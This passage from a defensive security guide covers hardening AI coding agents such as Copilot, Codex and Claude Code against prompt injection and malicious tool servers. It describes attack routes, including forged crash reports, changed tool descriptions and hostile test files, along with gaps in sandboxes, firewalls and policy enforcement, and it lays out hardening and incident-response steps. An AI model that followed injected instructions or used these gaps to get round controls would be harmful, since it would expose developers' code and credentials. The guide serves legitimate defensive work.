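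Microsoft advises firms to treat tool descriptions like system prompts and to review every change to those used by important agents. It also recommends "least agency", which means limiting what an agent may do on its own, in addition to limiting its access. For example, an agent with permission to send money might still need someone to approve each payment.

This advice applies equally to the web shop, although its agent writes code. However, the shop can follow it only if its client detects changed descriptions. Microsoft recommends several of its own products for detecting such attacks but gives no figures for how many they catch.

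### Where the defaults are weaker than the advice

Microsoft tells developers to restrict network access, but the Copilot sandbox in VS Code allows outbound connections by default. If the web shop's developer turned on the sandbox and changed nothing else, a malicious test file could still send out any secret it could read. Codex avoids this by keeping network access off by default.

Copilot cloud agent runs behind a firewall by default. GitHub says the default allowlist includes the package registries of popular programming languages because the agent needs to install dependencies. A forged crash report could therefore still lead the agent to download a malicious npm package, although the firewall could then stop the package from contacting an address that isn't on the list.

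The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its command line. Tool servers and the project's setup steps run outside it, and GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may bypass it. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) announced in April that organisations could set the firewall for all their repositories at once. By default, each repository has its own setting.

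Codex's cloud version makes stored secrets available while it installs dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts work. This keeps the secrets from an agent that follows a hostile instruction, but a hostile dependency can still run during setup, when both the secrets and network access are available.

VS Code and Claude Code now treat a project's tool servers differently. According to Microsoft's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, VS Code disables agents in an untrusted folder, but once the developer trusts the folder, it also trusts the servers declared in the project. Only servers from other sources can require a separate trust decision and a new prompt after a change. Mindgard had cited that prompt as a model for other clients, but under Microsoft's current description it would not protect a developer against a changed server entry in a repository. Anthropic describes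 a separate approval prompt for project servers in Claude Code, though some sessions skip it.

Codex always asks before a tool call if the server marks the tool as destructive, but a dishonest server can leave out the mark.

### Settings that administrators can lock

Managed settings let a firm set limits that a repository or developer cannot loosen. Anthropic lets Claude Code administrators disable the mode that bypasses permission checks, ignore permission rules from all other sources, and restrict tool servers and network addresses. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* describes similar controls for Codex. Administrators can forbid running without a sandbox, skip every hook except the firm's own, and block access to files such as SSH keys. On Windows, the block on file access applies to Codex's file tools but not to the commands it runs.

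A list of approved servers has to identify them reliably. GitHub's *MCP allowlists in enterprise managed settings* (2026) introduced such a list for Copilot on 6 August. Administrators can identify a remote server by its address and a local one by its exact command and arguments. They can also identify either kind by name, but GitHub offers this only as a convenience, because users can rename servers.

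Codex checks a server's name together with its address or command. In OpenAI's example of a local server, the command is a dedicated program, but many servers start through a general launcher such as npx, whose arguments determine which package runs. OpenAI doesn't mention whether Codex checks those arguments, so administrators should test whether a server still passes when its arguments name a different package.

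Some policies also fail to take effect when the tool cannot download them. Codex can fetch its policy from OpenAI, but if the fetch fails and no valid saved copy exists, it starts without that policy. Microsoft's *Manage AI settings in enterprise environments* describes a similar gap in VS Code. If the editor has never received the firm's server registry policy and the first fetch fails, that policy does not restrict servers. Firms can avoid both gaps by also installing a policy directly on each machine. Copilot's approved-server list fails more safely, because it blocks servers when the configuration is malformed.

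Claude Code may also ignore part of an administrator's policy, because by default it uses the highest-ranked source of managed settings and ignores most settings from the others. Suppose the web shop installs a strict settings file on every laptop, and an administrator later sets one unrelated option in Anthropic's web console. The console ranks higher, so Claude Code would ignore most of the strict file without warning. The `/status` command shows which source is active, and newer versions can merge the sources. Cloud sessions hosted by Anthropic don't read the laptop's file.

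A firm that uses several coding agents needs a policy for each. When Copilot's managed settings apply, Microsoft disables Claude and Codex inside VS Code by default because those two agents cannot enforce the settings. Administrators can allow them anyway, but they then run without Copilot's controls on permissions, servers and sandboxing.

### OWASP and the National Cyber Security Centre

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes widely used lists of software risks. It released a Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 and has a separate list for MCP. Microsoft classes its invoice attack under two entries in the agentic list, tool misuse and supply chain vulnerabilities. Teams can use these categories to check for types of attack they have overlooked, but they still have to work out which of their own servers and tokens make those attacks possible.

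In an essay for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that prompt injection may never go away. If he is right, a team should limit its agent's access before spending much effort on detectors. The essay is advice from a government body and places no legal duty on firms that use coding agents.

### What the logs record

After an attack, a team needs to know what the agent read, which commands it ran and which services it contacted. Codex can send these records to a firm's own logging system through OpenTelemetry, a common standard for monitoring software. The records include approval decisions and short extracts of tool results. OpenAI leaves this export off by default, so a firm that turns it on only after an incident will not have the earlier records.

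A vendor's central records may also have gaps. Anthropic's Compliance API does not record every tool call, file access or command in Claude Code, according to Classmethod's *I thought about how to determine organizational settings for Claude Enterprise*. The consultancy recommends combining the API with OpenTelemetry and with device and network logs. GitHub puts a link to the session log in each of its cloud agent's commit messages to make tracing easier.

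Firms can use hooks to add their own records. Anthropic gives an example hook that runs an audit script after every file edit, but it would miss changes made by a shell command or tool server. Microsoft warns that a hook may also fail. Copilot lets an action proceed if a policy hook takes too long, so a hook cannot guarantee a complete record.

Logs can contain source code, customer data and secrets, which makes them a target too. Codex omits the text of users' prompts from its logs by default, and OpenAI advises firms to keep that setting unless their policy explicitly permits storing prompts. This protects privacy, but investigators may then have to ask developers what they requested.

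### Hardening the web shop

The web shop's team can start with changes that take minutes and work even when nobody recognises an attack. The later steps take more effort or depend more on people.

1. Disconnect unused servers, such as the database server left over from a migration. This stops their descriptions and updates from reaching the agent, and removes their credentials from its reach. The team should check the client's own list of servers, because plugins and personal settings can add some that the repository does not mention. Forged crash reports can still arrive through the error tracker, which the agent needs.

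2. Replace the developer's broad token with one that covers only the shop's repository and expires soon. A deceived agent can then no longer use it to copy the payroll code. It can still make harmful changes to the shop, and other credentials on the laptop still work.

3. Run the client and its local servers in a container or virtual machine that does not include the developer's home folder. A hostile package or test can then no longer read her SSH keys or change her startup files. It can still take whatever is inside, including the shop's code and the agent's token. OpenAI gives the same warning about containers that hold Codex's own credentials.

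4. Limit the whole container to the network addresses the work requires. This stops stolen data from going directly to an attacker's server, including data that a local tool server has read. The attacker may still have an account on a permitted service, such as the code-hosting service. A private package registry would let the team block the public one as well.

5. Pin the code-hosting server, its dependencies and the editor extensions to reviewed versions. A malicious update then cannot reach every developer overnight. The error tracker's operator can still change its remote server at any time, and somebody has to install security fixes for the pinned software.

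6. Protect the files that direct the agent. The team can require a senior developer's approval for changes to AGENTS.md, skills and settings, make these files read-only to the agent, and use managed settings to allow only approved servers and hooks. This prevents a changed server entry in a pull request from starting another program, provided that the policy checks the full command. If the approved command runs a script in the repository, an attacker can change the script instead.

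7. Have a colleague review every pull request, including its tests and any new files. She should look especially for removed security checks, since none of the earlier steps can stop an agent from making a bad edit to the checkout page. She may still miss a subtle change. The pull request also won't show effects outside the repository, such as a deployment or a message sent through a tool server.

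8. Turn on logging and send the records to a place the agent cannot write to. This makes it harder for an attacker to hide what a hijacked agent did, and helps the team find other affected developers. Logging does not stop an attack that finishes before anyone looks.

9. Rehearse revoking credentials. The team should list every credential on one developer's machine, including her model API key and the login for the error tracker, then revoke and replace them all while measuring how long it takes. Practice shortens the time in which a thief can use a stolen credential, but cannot recover data that the thief has already copied.

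The first four steps help the shop most because they limit the damage from several kinds of attack. A small team might put off central logging, but it should not put off the last step for long. Making the list of credentials takes an hour or two and is better done before an incident than during one.

### After opening a suspect repository

If a developer downloads a stranger's project, trusts the folder, and then notices an unfamiliar tool server, she should first stop the agent and disconnect the machine from the network. Microsoft warns that closing a chat may leave background commands, other sessions and scheduled automations running, so she has to check those too. Disabling a scheduled automation prevents future runs but does not stop one already in progress.

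She should then use another computer to revoke the credentials that the suspect program could have read, starting with those that give the widest access, such as cloud keys and her main code-hosting token. She has to cancel each one at the service that issued it, because resetting the client's saved approvals leaves a stolen token valid. If she can't tell whether a program ran, she should assume that it did, because replacing a few keys unnecessarily does less harm than leaving an attacker with one that works.

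Once the credentials are cancelled, the team should compare the agent's tool calls with what the developer asked for, and distinguish proposed actions from completed ones. It should also check for changes that restoring the project's files will not undo. On the machine, these include new SSH keys and edits to startup files, client settings, hooks, saved notes and instruction files in other projects. On outside services, they include new access tokens, public repositories, pull requests and deployments.

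The team must also find out who else opened the repository. If the hostile file reached a shared branch, colleagues should stop using that branch until someone has removed the file. Anyone who has already run the file should follow the same steps.

If an unknown program ran directly on the laptop, reinstalling the system is safer than trying to find everything the program changed. If the developer had opened the project in a disposable virtual machine with no access to her own files, she could delete the virtual machine and replace only the credentials she had put inside it.
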